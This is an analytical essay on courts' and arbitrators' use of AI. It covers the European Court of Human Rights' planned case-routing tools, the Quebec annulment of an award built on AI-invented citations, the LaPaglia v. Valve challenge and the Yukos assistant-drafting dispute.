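| Chatbot for the Registry's internal documents | In testing | Answers staff questions about procedure |
| Case Processing Gateway | Partly built, AI tools in development | Routes applications to the right panel and prepares draft decisions |
| Online application form | Launch planned for 2027, AI to be added gradually | Translates and summarises applications and classifies complaints |
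| Chatbot for case law | Planned | Answers legal questions from the Court's judgments |

The Registry also lists Microsoft Copilot among its current tools, without describing what staff use it for.

As far as these documents show, a lawyer, a rule-based drafting program and a judge therefore produced each single-judge rejection in 2025. Nothing in them suggests that AI recommended rejecting anyone. The European Court of Human Rights states in its *Annual Report 2025* that it is exploring AI strictly for administrative and organisational purposes, with no role in its decisions.

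The planned Gateway seems unlikely to fit that description. Ryngielewicz expects it to collect the data needed to identify the legal problem in a new application and to send the case to a single judge, a committee or a chamber. It would then use the data almost automatically to prepare draft decisions. He added that part of this process would very soon be automated with AI tools that the Registry is developing. An application goes to a single judge because someone thinks it is hopeless, so a program that chose this route would have made much of the judgment behind a rejection before the judge saw the case. Ryngielewicz did say, of the online form, that a lawyer would check the data against the file and classify the complaints before the case reached a judge. Much depends on whether the lawyer does this before or after seeing the program's suggestion.

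Programs that academics build to predict the Court's judgments are a separate matter, although press reports sometimes confuse the two. In *What Future for Human Rights?*, Fikfak (2021) discusses the best-known example, a 2016 study in which computer scientists trained an algorithm on 600 judgments and tested it on 100 others. It correctly predicted whether the Court had found a violation about 79% of the time.

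This result is less impressive than it sounds. The algorithm used the text of the judgments, which the judges had written knowing the outcome, and its predictors for Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, included words such as "compensation" and "pecuniary". Fikfak points out that these words are unlikely to appear when there is no violation. "Ukraine" was another predictor. She checked all 2,868 Article 3 cases in HUDOC, the Court's public database, and found a violation in 87% of those against Ukraine, compared with 90% for Russia and 94% for Romania. So "Ukraine" was probably a predictor because of an oddity in the algorithm's sample. Someone who guessed "violation" in every Article 3 case against Russia would have been right more often than the algorithm was overall.

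HUDOC is also a poor source of training data for a program meant to filter new applications. It does not normally include single-judge rejections, so the program would be trained on very few of the cases it was meant to identify.

### Where Fikfak and Helfer draw the line

Fikfak and Helfer accept tools that support a human decision-maker but reject tools that predict outcomes. On Verfassungsblog, they assess a tool by whether it preserves what they consider essential to human judging, including discretion, dignity and attention to the individual case.

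One of their reasons for rejecting prediction is how the Court interprets the Convention. The judges treat it as a living instrument and apply it to situations its drafters never considered, such as climate change. An algorithm trained on old cases tends to reproduce old outcomes. It will classify the first people to bring a new kind of complaint with people who lost in the past, and if it helps to filter applications, the judges may never see the complaint that would have changed the law. Uneven data is another problem, as the Ukraine example shows. Human review does not reliably solve either problem, because of automation bias and its opposite, discounting bias, in which people dismiss a correct recommendation.

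The Court's lawyers also learn from old cases and can be just as slow to recognise a new argument, but there are many of them and they do not all make the same mistake. A single program would probably treat every similar application the same way, across all 46 countries.

At the Council of Europe meeting in May 2026, Fikfak applied the line to admissibility. She would keep AI away from questions that involve a lot of discretion, such as whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded". In single-judge work, a program may therefore calculate whether the teacher's application arrived in time, but it should not suggest that her complaint has no merit. The Gateway's AI tools would cross the line if they were used to pick out single-judge cases as manifestly ill-founded.

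In *AI and Courts*, Fikfak and Helfer (2026) do not dispute that these tools sort cases faster and give judges and staff more time for difficult ones, but they want courts to accept conditions for using them. Fikfak argues that, before introducing a tool, a court should publish a human rights impact assessment and test how its lawyers respond to the tool's recommendations. The test should measure whether applicants win or lose more often as a result, not just whether the lawyers work faster. The last condition is that the parties be told whether the tribunal accepted, modified or rejected the tool's recommendation.

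### Does disclosure help someone who cannot appeal?

Suppose the Court adopted this last proposal, and the teacher's letter included the line "automated recommendation: inadmissible; accepted". She still could not appeal. If the Court rejected her application for being late, she could check the dates herself without knowing that a program had calculated them. If the letter said there was no appearance of a violation, she would know that a judge had agreed with a program's recommendation, but not why her complaint showed no apparent violation.

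The notice would also leave out the Registry lawyer, who matters most. In Strasbourg, a program's recommendation would normally go to this lawyer, who would then make a proposal to the judge. She might have accepted the recommendation in ten seconds, or rejected it, studied the file for two hours and reached the same result for better reasons. To be informative, the notice would have to record what both the lawyer and the judge did.

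Notices would be more useful in aggregate. If the Court published the totals, researchers and member states could see, for example, that lawyers accepted 99.7% of recommendations in cases against one country and 92% in cases against another, and could ask for an explanation. That might lead the Court to correct the tool, which would help later applicants but not the teacher, unless the Court also reexamined old cases.

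Fikfak told the Council of Europe that if flawed decisions made with the help of AI become precedents, people will call for redress and challenge decisions that are already final. But she is wary of a general right to challenge such decisions, because the Court would need several separate tracks for reviewing claims and would lose much of the time that automation had saved. She prefers to introduce the tools slowly and test them first. This is sensible advice for a court choosing its tools, but it doesn't help people already harmed by an inadequately tested one.

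### Ways back into a closed case

Rule 81 of the Rules of Court lets the Court correct clerical errors, miscalculations and obvious mistakes in a decision or judgment, on its own initiative or if a party asks within one month. As in arbitration, a correction cannot change the judge's conclusion.

Rule 80 allows revision of a "judgment", but a single judge gives a "decision". The teacher would therefore have to persuade the Court to apply the rule by analogy, even though Article 27 makes the decision final. Under Rule 80, a party can ask for revision within six months of learning of a fact that might have had a decisive influence, if the Court did not know the fact and the party could not reasonably have known it. The wording "might" is somewhat more generous than the ICJ's.

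She would then have to show that the fact might have been decisive, and the Court applies this condition strictly. In 1978 it found that British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland were inhuman and degrading but not torture. Ireland asked for revision in 2014, relying on newly released documents about what the British government had known of the methods' long-term effects. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018), the Court refused by six votes to one, partly because the 1978 judgment had not based the distinction on those effects. If the teacher discovered that nobody had checked a program's recommendation, she would face the same difficulty as a state with an unread draft in The Hague, because the discovery would not show whether her complaint had merit.

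The Court has also recognised an inherent power, not mentioned in its rules, to reopen a case that it had declared inadmissible, in decisions such as *Des Fours Walderode v. the Czech Republic* (2004). It uses this power only in exceptional circumstances, where it made a manifest error about the facts or in applying the admissibility conditions. This is the teacher's best chance in Strasbourg if the mistake is plain. If, for example, the program counted the four months from the date of the national judgment instead of the date she received it, she can send the Court the stamped envelope and ask it to look again. She does not need to prove that a program made the mistake, or that nobody supervised the program.

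The power to reopen a case is of little use to an applicant if the mistake is one of judgment. A lawyer who lets a program decide that a complaint is ill-founded has failed to supervise it, but the result is not a manifest error unless the complaint was obviously good. The practice therefore protects applicants against some wrong results, whether or not software caused them, but not against a lack of supervision as such. Reopening is also at the Court's discretion, and applicants may not ask for it because they receive a letter saying they cannot appeal.

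An applicant can in principle apply again, but the Convention bars an application that is substantially the same as an earlier one unless it contains relevant new information. A single judge also takes an average of three to six months after registration to decide, so the four-month limit for applying has usually passed by the time the rejection arrives.

### Achabal Puertas v. Spain

Outside Strasbourg, the teacher can turn to the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva, a body of 18 experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Her complaint would be against her own state, since the Committee has no authority over the Strasbourg court. If the Committee found a violation, the Court's rejection would still stand, but she would have an international finding in her favour. States do not treat the Committee's findings as binding in the way the Court's judgments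 are.

The Optional Protocol bars the UN Human Rights Committee from taking a case only while another international body is examining it. Many European states, including Spain, have added reservations that also exclude cases another body has already examined. For these states, a summary rejection in Strasbourg blocks a later complaint to the Committee if it counts as an examination.

The Committee had to decide this in *Achabal Puertas v. Spain* (2013). María Cruz Achabal Puertas alleged that Spanish police had tortured her while holding her incommunicado in 1996. She went to the Committee after the Strasbourg court rejected her application in a brief letter.

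Under the Committee's established approach, a rejection counts as an examination of the matter if the reasons include some consideration of the merits, but not if they are purely procedural, such as a missed deadline. The Committee normally treats the formula that a complaint reveals no violation as including such consideration, which should have ended the case. But it held that the reasoning in the letter was so limited that it could not assume the Court had considered the merits sufficiently. It therefore examined the complaint and found against Spain.

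The Committee considered what an outsider could infer from the letter, without investigating how the Court had worked or who had drafted the letter. Courts are usually presumed to have considered what was before them, as the ICJ was when it treated its judges as knowing everything in the case file. The Committee declined to presume this from a formula. An applicant could similarly argue that a standard reason generated by a software module, together with a notice that the judge accepted a recommendation, does not show that anyone considered the merits. The argument is reasonable, but the Committee tied its conclusion to the particular circumstances of the case and might not accept this extension of it.

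Fuller reasons could weaken this route. The Court now sends a separate decision with somewhat more detailed grounds, which makes it easier for a state to argue that the judge examined the merits. A program that wrote three fluent paragraphs on each complaint would make that argument easier still, even if nobody had read the file. The teacher, who has no appeal in Strasbourg, might then have a weaker claim to be heard in Geneva than if she had received a one-line rejection. The Committee could avoid this by asking for evidence of how the Court reached the decision, but it has no power to obtain the Court's internal records.

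She also has to act in reasonable time. The Committee may treat a complaint as an abuse if it arrives more than five years after the last national remedy or, if another international procedure followed, more than three years after that procedure ended.

### Rules for lawyers and rules for the Court

In November 2026 the Court barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years because she had filed observations full of false references. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), she had cited nonexistent cases, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. She admitted using AI tools and described the problem as inaccuracies and citation errors.

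The chamber dealing with the case did not accept that description. It found repeated substantive errors, many of which she could have discovered with a cursory search of HUDOC, and concluded that she had not checked some references at all. In its view, a reasonably competent lawyer has to verify every AI-generated reference and argument against an authoritative source. The chamber also held that she had harmed the administration of justice, because the Court had spent considerable time verifying her observations and corresponding about them.

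The president approved the exclusion on 13 November. UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years* (2026) reports that this was the first use of Rule 44D, which allows such exclusions. UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants* adds that the ban covers pending and future cases. The ban does not affect the applicant's second lawyer.

The Court has apparently published no comparable rule for its own judges and staff. It does have guidelines, which Ryngielewicz presented in May 2026. Under them, human supervision is essential, AI must assist judges and not replace them, and the Court must be open about its use of AI and regularly review the tools' performance and risks. These principles are good, but they do not specify what a Registry lawyer must check before sending a proposal to a judge, and they give an applicant no remedy if the lawyer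 checks nothing.

The Court's resolution on judicial ethics also binds its judges. Since January 2025 the president has been able to consult an Ethics Council of five senior judges when a colleague asks for advice, and in September 2025 the Court amended its rules to state the resolution's importance. The Court's annual report describes these changes without mentioning AI. The only formal sanction in the Convention is dismissal, which nobody would use over an unchecked summary. It requires two thirds of the other judges to decide that a colleague no longer meets the conditions of office.

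The closest thing to a detailed standard is a set of guidelines on generative AI from another Council of Europe body, its commission on the efficiency of justice. Jan Spoenle, a German judge on the commission's AI working group, presented them at the same meeting. The guidelines advise courts not to delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, and to let judges opt out of receiving its suggestions. However, they are advice to courts in general, and an applicant cannot enforce them in Strasbourg.

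The Court could publish a duty to check even though there are reasons to treat the two groups differently. A lawyer acts for one side and may be tempted to mislead, and a power to punish judges for how they prepare cases could threaten their independence. The Court could still require Registry lawyers to compare every AI-generated summary with the original form and record that they had done so, which would be no more than the chamber expected of the Romanian lawyer.

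The member states can ask for this while a Council of Europe drafting group prepares its report on the Court's use of new technologies, which is due by 2027. A draft is on the agenda for the group's second meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *New drafting group on the use of new technologies by the ECtHR* (2026).

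## The Quebec award annulled because the arbitrator relied on AI

In April 2026 a judge in Montreal annulled an arbitral award because every authority supporting the arbitrator's legal reasoning was fictitious, apparently invented by an AI program. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The dispute was domestic, between a Quebec care provider and a Quebec health authority. But the judge relied on a ground for annulment that closely resembles one in the New York Convention, so lawyers are likely to cite his decision in international cases.

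### A notice two and a half years late

Osman, a company that runs a residential care centre, signed two agreements with the public health authority for central Montreal (now part of Santé Québec) in August 2019. According to the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the first resident arrived only in July 2022, and Osman wanted to be paid for the time in between. ARIHQ, the association that represents such centres, estimated the claim at C$1,225,000.

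The agreements incorporated a dispute procedure that ARIHQ had negotiated with the health ministry. A centre had 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement, unless ARIHQ and the authority agreed in writing to extend the deadline. The parties would then together choose a single arbitrator from a list of ten to decide the dispute. The authority gave Osman its final refusal on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years after the 90 days had run out.

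The authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as late. ARIHQ and Osman answered that the 90-day deadline clause was invalid because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to agree on their own limitation period (the time within which a claimant must sue). Without the clause, the claim would fall under the three-year statutory period for breach of contract, which had not yet ended when counted from the refusal in November 2021. Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day in July 2025. On 8 August he held that the clause was valid and dismissed the claim.

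### Two arguments for annulment

ARIHQ and Osman applied to the Superior Court in early November, a few days before the three-month deadline. Quebec law allows no appeal against an award. A court can annul one only on the grounds listed in the Code of Civil Procedure and may not re-examine the merits, so the judge, Martin Sheehan, could not annul the award just because it was surprising or legally weak.

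The applicants first argued that the award violated public policy because it enforced an illegal limitation period. Sheehan rejected this argument. An arbitrator's mistake about a public policy rule is not enough to annul an award. The court looks only at the result, and this result was compatible with Quebec law. In a 2012 case about a construction contract, Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a clause that required notice of a claim within 120 days. It reasoned that a claimant who misses such a deadline never acquires the right to sue, so the clause does not shorten the time for suing.

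The applicants also argued that the parties had not received the procedure they had agreed on, because the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to a generative AI tool. Their evidence was in his footnotes. He had cited five authorities in support of his own reasoning:

- an article on time limits attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, which nobody could find;
- two Court of Appeal decisions and one Superior Court decision that do not exist, with reference numbers that belong to unrelated cases;
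- an arbitral award about a Montreal hospital, which Quebec's legal information service confirmed does not exist.

The arbitrator cited the hospital award to show that another tribunal had accepted a 30-day deadline set by contract. A real decision with a similar reference number also concerns a 30-day deadline, but one set by the Labour Code. All the other cases in the annulled award appear in the passages that summarise the parties' arguments.

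### From false citations to delegation

The health authority pointed out that the Code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but thought a serious breach of the procedure the parties had chosen could take many forms, including delegation. He derived the rule against delegation from several existing duties. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They must also give reasons, and Sheehan quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that a judge often discovers only while writing the reasons that her first impression was wrong.

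He concluded that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision himself. An arbitrator may still use clerks, research assistants, translators and citation help, as long as he remains responsible for the text.

The argument about secrecy is the least convincing. Sheehan wrote that an AI tool stores whatever a user enters and may later reveal it to other users, which is true of only some tools. If entering a draft into a program always breached the secrecy of deliberations, an arbitrator could not even use one to correct grammar, which Sheehan does not object to. The argument about writing reasons is much better, because it is based on what the parties lose when a program writes the reasons.

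The authority also relied on Federal Court rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' files. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. Finally, the authority argued that he should hear an expert before finding that anyone had used AI. He answered that the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Seeing that a reference number leads to a different case also requires no expert.

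The Quebec Superior Court therefore found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result. Sheehan considered this conclusion inevitable because all the authorities were invented.

The footnotes prove that the arbitrator did not read the cases he cited, because those cases do not exist. They also make it very likely that a language model was involved, since people rarely invent five authorities with plausible reference numbers. But they do not show that the model decided the case. An arbitrator who let a program write the whole award could end up with the same footnotes as one who wrote the award himself and asked a program for citations.

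### The arbitrator's account

Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication, that he had drafted the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", as Mayer Brown reports. He acknowledged he had not checked them and said he had relied on the service in good faith. The judgment does not discuss this account.

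Parts of the award fit Jeanniot's account. Three early paragraphs defend the 90-day clause on general grounds, such as freedom of contract and the need for speed, without citing anyone. An arbitrator who had reasoned first might well write this, although a language model could have written it too. But the tool seems to have contributed more than footnotes, because several paragraphs only report what the invented courts had supposedly held. So even if his account is accurate, he probably let the tool add statements of law to his award and signed it without knowing whether they were true.

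Some of those statements were wrong on an important point. In Quebec law, "forfeiture" means losing a right of action because a fixed deadline has passed, and Sheehan notes that only legislation can impose it. The arbitrator treated the 90-day deadline as a forfeiture that the parties had agreed to by contract, and the three invented court decisions all confirmed that such a clause is lawful. If he had looked for real cases, he would probably have found that this theory did not work. He might then have reached the same result by relying on the Court of Appeal's 2012 decision, or changed his mind. An arbitrator in another dispute over the same issue had apparently reached a different conclusion.

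Sheehan does not connect his discussions of forfeiture and AI, but together they give the best answer to Jeanniot. Someone who forms a view first and looks for authority afterwards still tests that view, because the search may turn up nothing or produce a case against it. A language model asked for supporting cases may make them up, and then the view is never tested.

Jeanniot's defenders could reply that judges often form a view before looking at the precedents and leave the citations to a clerk. If a clerk had added five genuine cases and the arbitrator had not read them, he would have delegated just as much, but nobody would have known and no court would have annulled the award. This is a good objection to the word "delegation". The evidence showed, more narrowly, that meaningful human supervision was missing. The arbitrator had a month between the hearing and the award, was competent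 to check five references, and could have deleted any of them. Sheehan's finding that he abdicated his role of reviewing the result is better supported, and Jeanniot has more or less admitted the facts behind it.

### When an award survives

Sheehan added that courts should not annul every award that contains false references or that an arbitrator drafted with AI. The arbitrator may have used AI very little, or only on a minor issue. A court has to weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the procedure and the effect on the award. A court would probably uphold an award that rests on ten genuine cases and one invented case about the rate of interest, except perhaps on the interest.

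In ARIHQ the invented cases were central to the reasoning. Sheehan concluded that the breach had probably had an important effect on the result, because a party could reasonably believe that the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had checked the cases. This test is fairly generous to the losing party, which does not have to prove that it would have won. It is closer to the committee's approach in *Eiser v. Spain* than to the stricter one in *Wena v. Egypt*.

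Sheehan moves quickly from what a party could reasonably believe to what probably happened. He had just cited a real precedent in favour of the arbitrator's result, so it is not obvious that an hour of research would have changed the outcome. The conflicting decision by another arbitrator makes his finding defensible, but a stricter judge could have upheld the award on the same evidence.

He also observed that a court hearing an appeal might uphold a correct decision despite a procedural breach. A court barred from reviewing the merits cannot assure the losing party that the result was right, so it has reason to insist more strongly that the arbitrator did his own work.

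The test is harder to apply when the citations are real. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without glaring signs such as hallucinations. Suppose an arbitrator has a program write all his reasons using cases from a genuine legal database. This arbitrator would have delegated far more than Jeanniot says he did, but the award would contain nothing suspicious. If legal AI tools get better at citing real cases, the kind of proof that succeeded in Quebec will become rarer, even if arbitrators delegate more.

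Sheehan annulled the award with costs and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The new arbitrator must decide again whether the notice came too late, and may well dismiss the claim a second time, this time citing real authorities. Neither Mayer Brown nor Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* mentions an appeal. The judgment is a trial court's decision on a new question, so higher courts could still disagree.

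### LaPaglia v. Valve

A similar challenge failed in the United States in December 2025, before the judge considered whether the arbitrator used AI. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. He claimed in arbitration that Valve's violations of competition law had made him overpay. The arbitrator heard his case together with 22 other customers' cases and rejected his claims. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes his petition to a federal court as the first attempt to find out whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role.

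LaPaglia also complained that the arbitrator had joined the cases without his consent and had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. On AI, his lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, relied on this evidence:

- The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year, although the hearing had lasted ten days and produced a transcript of 2,000 pages.
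- He had told the parties that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos.
- During a break he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club.
- The award contained statements about the games industry that had no source and did not appear in the record, for example that the platform Roblox was succeeding with horror elements.
- A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the paragraph about Roblox, and it replied that the wording suggested AI.

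ChatGPT's reply is almost worthless as evidence, because a chatbot cannot reliably tell who wrote a text. Valve treated it as LaPaglia's only evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reports that Valve also said an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting citations fabricated by AI. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

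Valve's summary was a little unfair, since LaPaglia had other evidence. But that evidence doesn't show that the arbitrator used the program for the award. The short deadline and the holiday show only that he was in a hurry, and the aviation article shows only that he knew how to use the program.

The statements without a source are more serious. Roblox hosts user-made games, including horror games, so the arbitrator's sentence about it may have been true, even though the petition calls Roblox a children's game with no horror elements. But the parties should have had a chance to respond to that sentence, whether it came from a program, a newspaper or the arbitrator's memory. LaPaglia might have had a stronger argument if he had complained directly about the lack of that chance, because he would not have had to prove that anyone used AI.

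In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California never reached these questions. The judge explained that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over a request to annul an award. LaPaglia had to show either that his petition raised a question of federal law or that more than $75,000 was at stake between citizens of different states. His arbitration claims involved federal competition law, but the judge could look only at the petition, which concerned the arbitrator's conduct. The award was for zero dollars, and he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. He argued that his lawyers' fees would bring the total above $75,000 but gave no figures to support this.

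A state court might have had jurisdiction, but Valve had already asked one in Washington to confirm the award, six weeks before LaPaglia filed his petition. Valve told the federal judge that the state court had confirmed it in June 2025. The case therefore produced no ruling on AI, but it suggests that someone with a small claim can find it hard to get a federal court to consider how an arbitrator reached a decision.

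### Using the argument in international cases

Wolters Kluwer notes that the Quebec ground closely matches Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention and Article 34(2)(a)(iv) of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which many countries have used as a template for their arbitration statutes. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, also compares the ground with the Convention. If the arbitral procedure departed from the parties' agreement, the Model Law article allows a court to annul the award, and the Convention article allows a court to refuse to enforce it.

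English and French law use different wording. The table compares the grounds that fit a case like ARIHQ best.

| Law | What the losing party must show | Required effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, Article 646 | The arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure | The court weighs the effect of a significant breach |
| New York Convention, Article V(1)(d) | The same | Most courts want a substantial defect or a causal link to the award |
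| Model Law, Article 34(2)(a)(iv) | The same | Courts generally require a certain seriousness, case by case |
| England, section 68 | A serious irregularity, such as a breach of the duty of fairness | The tribunal might well have decided differently |
| France, Article 1520 | The tribunal did not comply with its mandate, or relied on material the parties could not discuss | The program in effect decided, or the material determined the outcome |

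An ordinary arbitration clause does not mention AI, so a party relying on the Convention or the Model Law would need Sheehan's argument that choosing an arbitrator implies a right to that person's own decision. Most courts would probably accept that argument, because the rule that arbitrators may not delegate their decision is much older than AI.

Courts are more likely to disagree about the breach's effect on the result. Some courts applying the Convention refuse enforcement only if the outcome would have been different without the breach. Wolters Kluwer sees a direct causal link between the unchecked citations and the outcome in ARIHQ, but Sheehan found only that the breach probably had an important effect. In a court that applies this stricter test, the health authority would have a good chance of saving the award by citing the 2012 precedent.

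### England and France

In England the losing party must show "substantial injustice", meaning that the tribunal might well have reached another conclusion without the irregularity. Mayer Brown suggests that a tribunal may breach its duty of fairness if it uses invented authorities in its reasoning and the parties had no chance to address them. In *P v. D* (2019) the High Court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness.

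This argument fits the facts of ARIHQ. If the arbitrator had sent the parties his list of authorities before he decided, either side's lawyers could quickly have told him that the cases did not exist. ARIHQ and Osman had also complained that they were denied a hearing, but they withdrew that argument in court. In London, it would have been their main argument, and they would have had to act faster, because English law normally allows only 28 days from the award to challenge it.

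Under section 73 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a party that takes part in an arbitration without raising an objection also loses the right to raise it later, unless it shows that it could not have discovered the grounds with reasonable diligence. This resembles the negligence condition that defeated Tunisia at the International Court of Justice. If one side's lawyers cite invented cases and the other side does not check them, a court may well refuse to hear the complaint after the award, because checking a citation takes a few minutes. But a party cannot object in advance to cases that first appear in the award, so Mayer Brown concludes that section 73 cannot apply when the tribunal introduces the false authorities.

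It might apply if an arbitrator said during the hearing that he planned to use a program to draft the award. A party who kept silent then and complained only after losing would struggle to explain why. The remark about the aviation article in LaPaglia's case is probably not enough, but a cautious lawyer would have asked a follow-up question.

Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. Mayer Brown thinks that if a program had in effect replaced the arbitrator, this rule would support an application to annul the award under Article 1520, on the ground that the tribunal did not comply with its mandate. However, Article 1450 belongs to the Code's rules on domestic arbitration, so in an international case a party could probably use it only as an analogy. If a French court believed Jeanniot's account, this ground might fail, because by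 that account he did decide the case. The parties could then complain that the tribunal had relied on material they never had a chance to discuss, but they would have to show that this material determined the outcome.

None of these provisions applies to ICSID awards, but an annulment committee could still treat ARIHQ as a persuasive example of a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure. The state in the mining case could not use Sheehan's method of proof, because its evidence is a former assistant's statement rather than false citations that anyone can check.

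### Guidance from arbitral institutions

Mayer Brown lists several bodies that have published guidance on AI in arbitration: the arbitration institutions of Stockholm (SCC), Vienna (VIAC) and China (CIETAC), the American Arbitration Association (AAA) with its international division, and the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC).

Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check a program's output against trusted sources and disclose the tool to the parties. Jeanniot's conduct, as he describes it, would have failed at least the verification requirement. JAMS, an AAA competitor, has issued guidelines only on handling disputes about AI systems, not on arbitrators' own use of AI. The SVAMC guidelines are the clearest on delegation, forbidding arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool.

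Neither Mayer Brown nor Bloomberg Government describes any consequence, for the award or the arbitrator, of breaching these bodies' guidance. An institution could presumably stop appointing someone who ignored its guidance, but that would not help a party who had already lost. In ARIHQ, Mondaq notes, the parties had agreed on arbitration without an institution, so no institution's guidance applied, and the court annulled the award under the general law.

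Parties can make the guidance binding. If their agreement, or an order they accept at the start of the case, requires the arbitrator to verify every citation and disclose every AI tool used, an arbitrator who doesn't has departed from the agreed procedure. The losing party could then invoke the New York Convention or the Model Law without first arguing that the duty exists, though it would still have to show that the breach was serious enough. Mayer Brown advises parties to settle these rules early in each dispute rather than in the arbitration clause, because the tools change quickly. Early in a dispute, neither side knows who will lose, so both have a reason to agree.

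## Proving who wrote an award: the Yukos and Singapore cases

A party whose arbitration agreement forbids delegation still has to prove that the arbitrator delegated. In the Quebec case, the invented citations provided most of the evidence. If the citations are genuine, the losing party has much less evidence. The arbitrators' signatures show that they adopted the text but not who did the reasoning. The arbitrators know, but they deliberate in secret, and courts rarely make them testify about it.

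There is good reason for this reluctance, because many losing parties would question arbitrators about their drafts if they could, and an arbitrator who had changed her mind halfway through would have to explain why to the side that lost. Challengers have therefore looked for evidence outside the deliberations, such as bills, writing style and mistakes in the award. In the older cases, the suspected author was a human assistant.

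### The assistant in the Yukos arbitrations

In July 2014, three arbitrators sitting in The Hague ordered Russia to pay just over $50 billion to three shareholders of Yukos, an oil company. They found that Russia had used tax measures to bankrupt Yukos so that it could acquire the company's assets and remove its chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a potential rival to President Putin. These were not ICSID arbitrations, so Russia could ask the Dutch courts to set the awards aside.

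One of Russia's complaints concerned the tribunal's assistant, the lawyer Martin Valasek. According to Puertas and Álvarez, in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, the tribunal had introduced him as a contact for the parties' enquiries. But he billed 2,625 hours for the second phase of the case, while the arbitrators billed an average of 1,661 hours each. Two secretaries handled the administration and billed another 5,232 hours between them. Russia concluded that Valasek must have worked on the substance of the awards.

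Russia asked for a rough breakdown of his work. The tribunal and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the Hague institution that administered the cases, refused because providing one would conflict with the confidentiality of the deliberations.

Russia then turned to two forensic linguists, Chaski and Daelemans. They used software to identify writing habits in earlier texts by Valasek and the three arbitrators, and looked for those habits in the awards. These methods usually rely on habits that writers do not consciously control, such as how often they use common words or how they build sentences. They examined the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages, and were more than 95% certain that Valasek had written a large part of them. Chaski put his share at no less than 60 to 70%, and Daelemans put it at no less than 41%.

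Both figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other, but the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the method. The method also identifies only the person who chose the words. If an arbitrator explained her conclusions to Valasek and he wrote them up, the text would be in his style even though the reasoning was hers.

### What the Dutch courts decided

The District Court in The Hague annulled the awards in 2016 for a reason unrelated to Valasek. Russia had signed but never ratified the Energy Charter Treaty, the investment treaty behind the claims, so the judges held that it had not agreed to arbitrate. The Hague Court of Appeal (2020) disagreed, so it had to consider Russia's other complaints, including the one about the assistant.

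The appeal judges assumed that Valasek had written significant parts of the awards, without deciding whether the linguists were right, and still rejected the complaint. As Puertas and Álvarez report, the judges accepted that linguists can tell who probably wrote a text, but not whether the writer acted on his own authority or on someone else's instructions.

Russia had argued that an assistant might be allowed to write memoranda for the arbitrators but not the decisive parts of an award. The judges did not think this distinction mattered, because in either case an arbitrator has to check the assistant's text for correctness and completeness and can then take responsibility for it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a tribunal may decide how much drafting to give an assistant. Annulment would require something more serious, such as leaving the substantive decisions to Valasek or giving him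 final responsibility for part of the awards. Russia had not argued that the arbitrators accepted his drafts indiscriminately.

The judges also refused to draw conclusions from the hours or the missing breakdown. They reasoned that organising the material in such a large case takes a long time, and that a tribunal does not admit its assistant took part in its deliberations by keeping them confidential. They agreed that the tribunal should have told the parties more about Valasek's role, but did not consider this failure serious enough to annul the awards.

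Russia therefore had to show what the arbitrators had done with the drafts, while the tribunal could withhold the records that might show it. Puertas and Álvarez note that some will see this as demanding evidence that a challenger can hardly obtain. They argue that secrecy is not a compelling reason to deny the parties a general description of an assistant's functions. This seems right, because an entry such as "drafted the chapter on damages from the chairman's outline, 400 hours" reveals nothing about how anyone voted.

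The result is still defensible on the evidence. The three arbitrators worked an average of 1,661 hours each, about ten months of full-time work, and together they worked almost twice as many hours as Valasek. This doesn't prove that the arbitrators checked his drafts, but it makes it hard to believe that they simply signed them.

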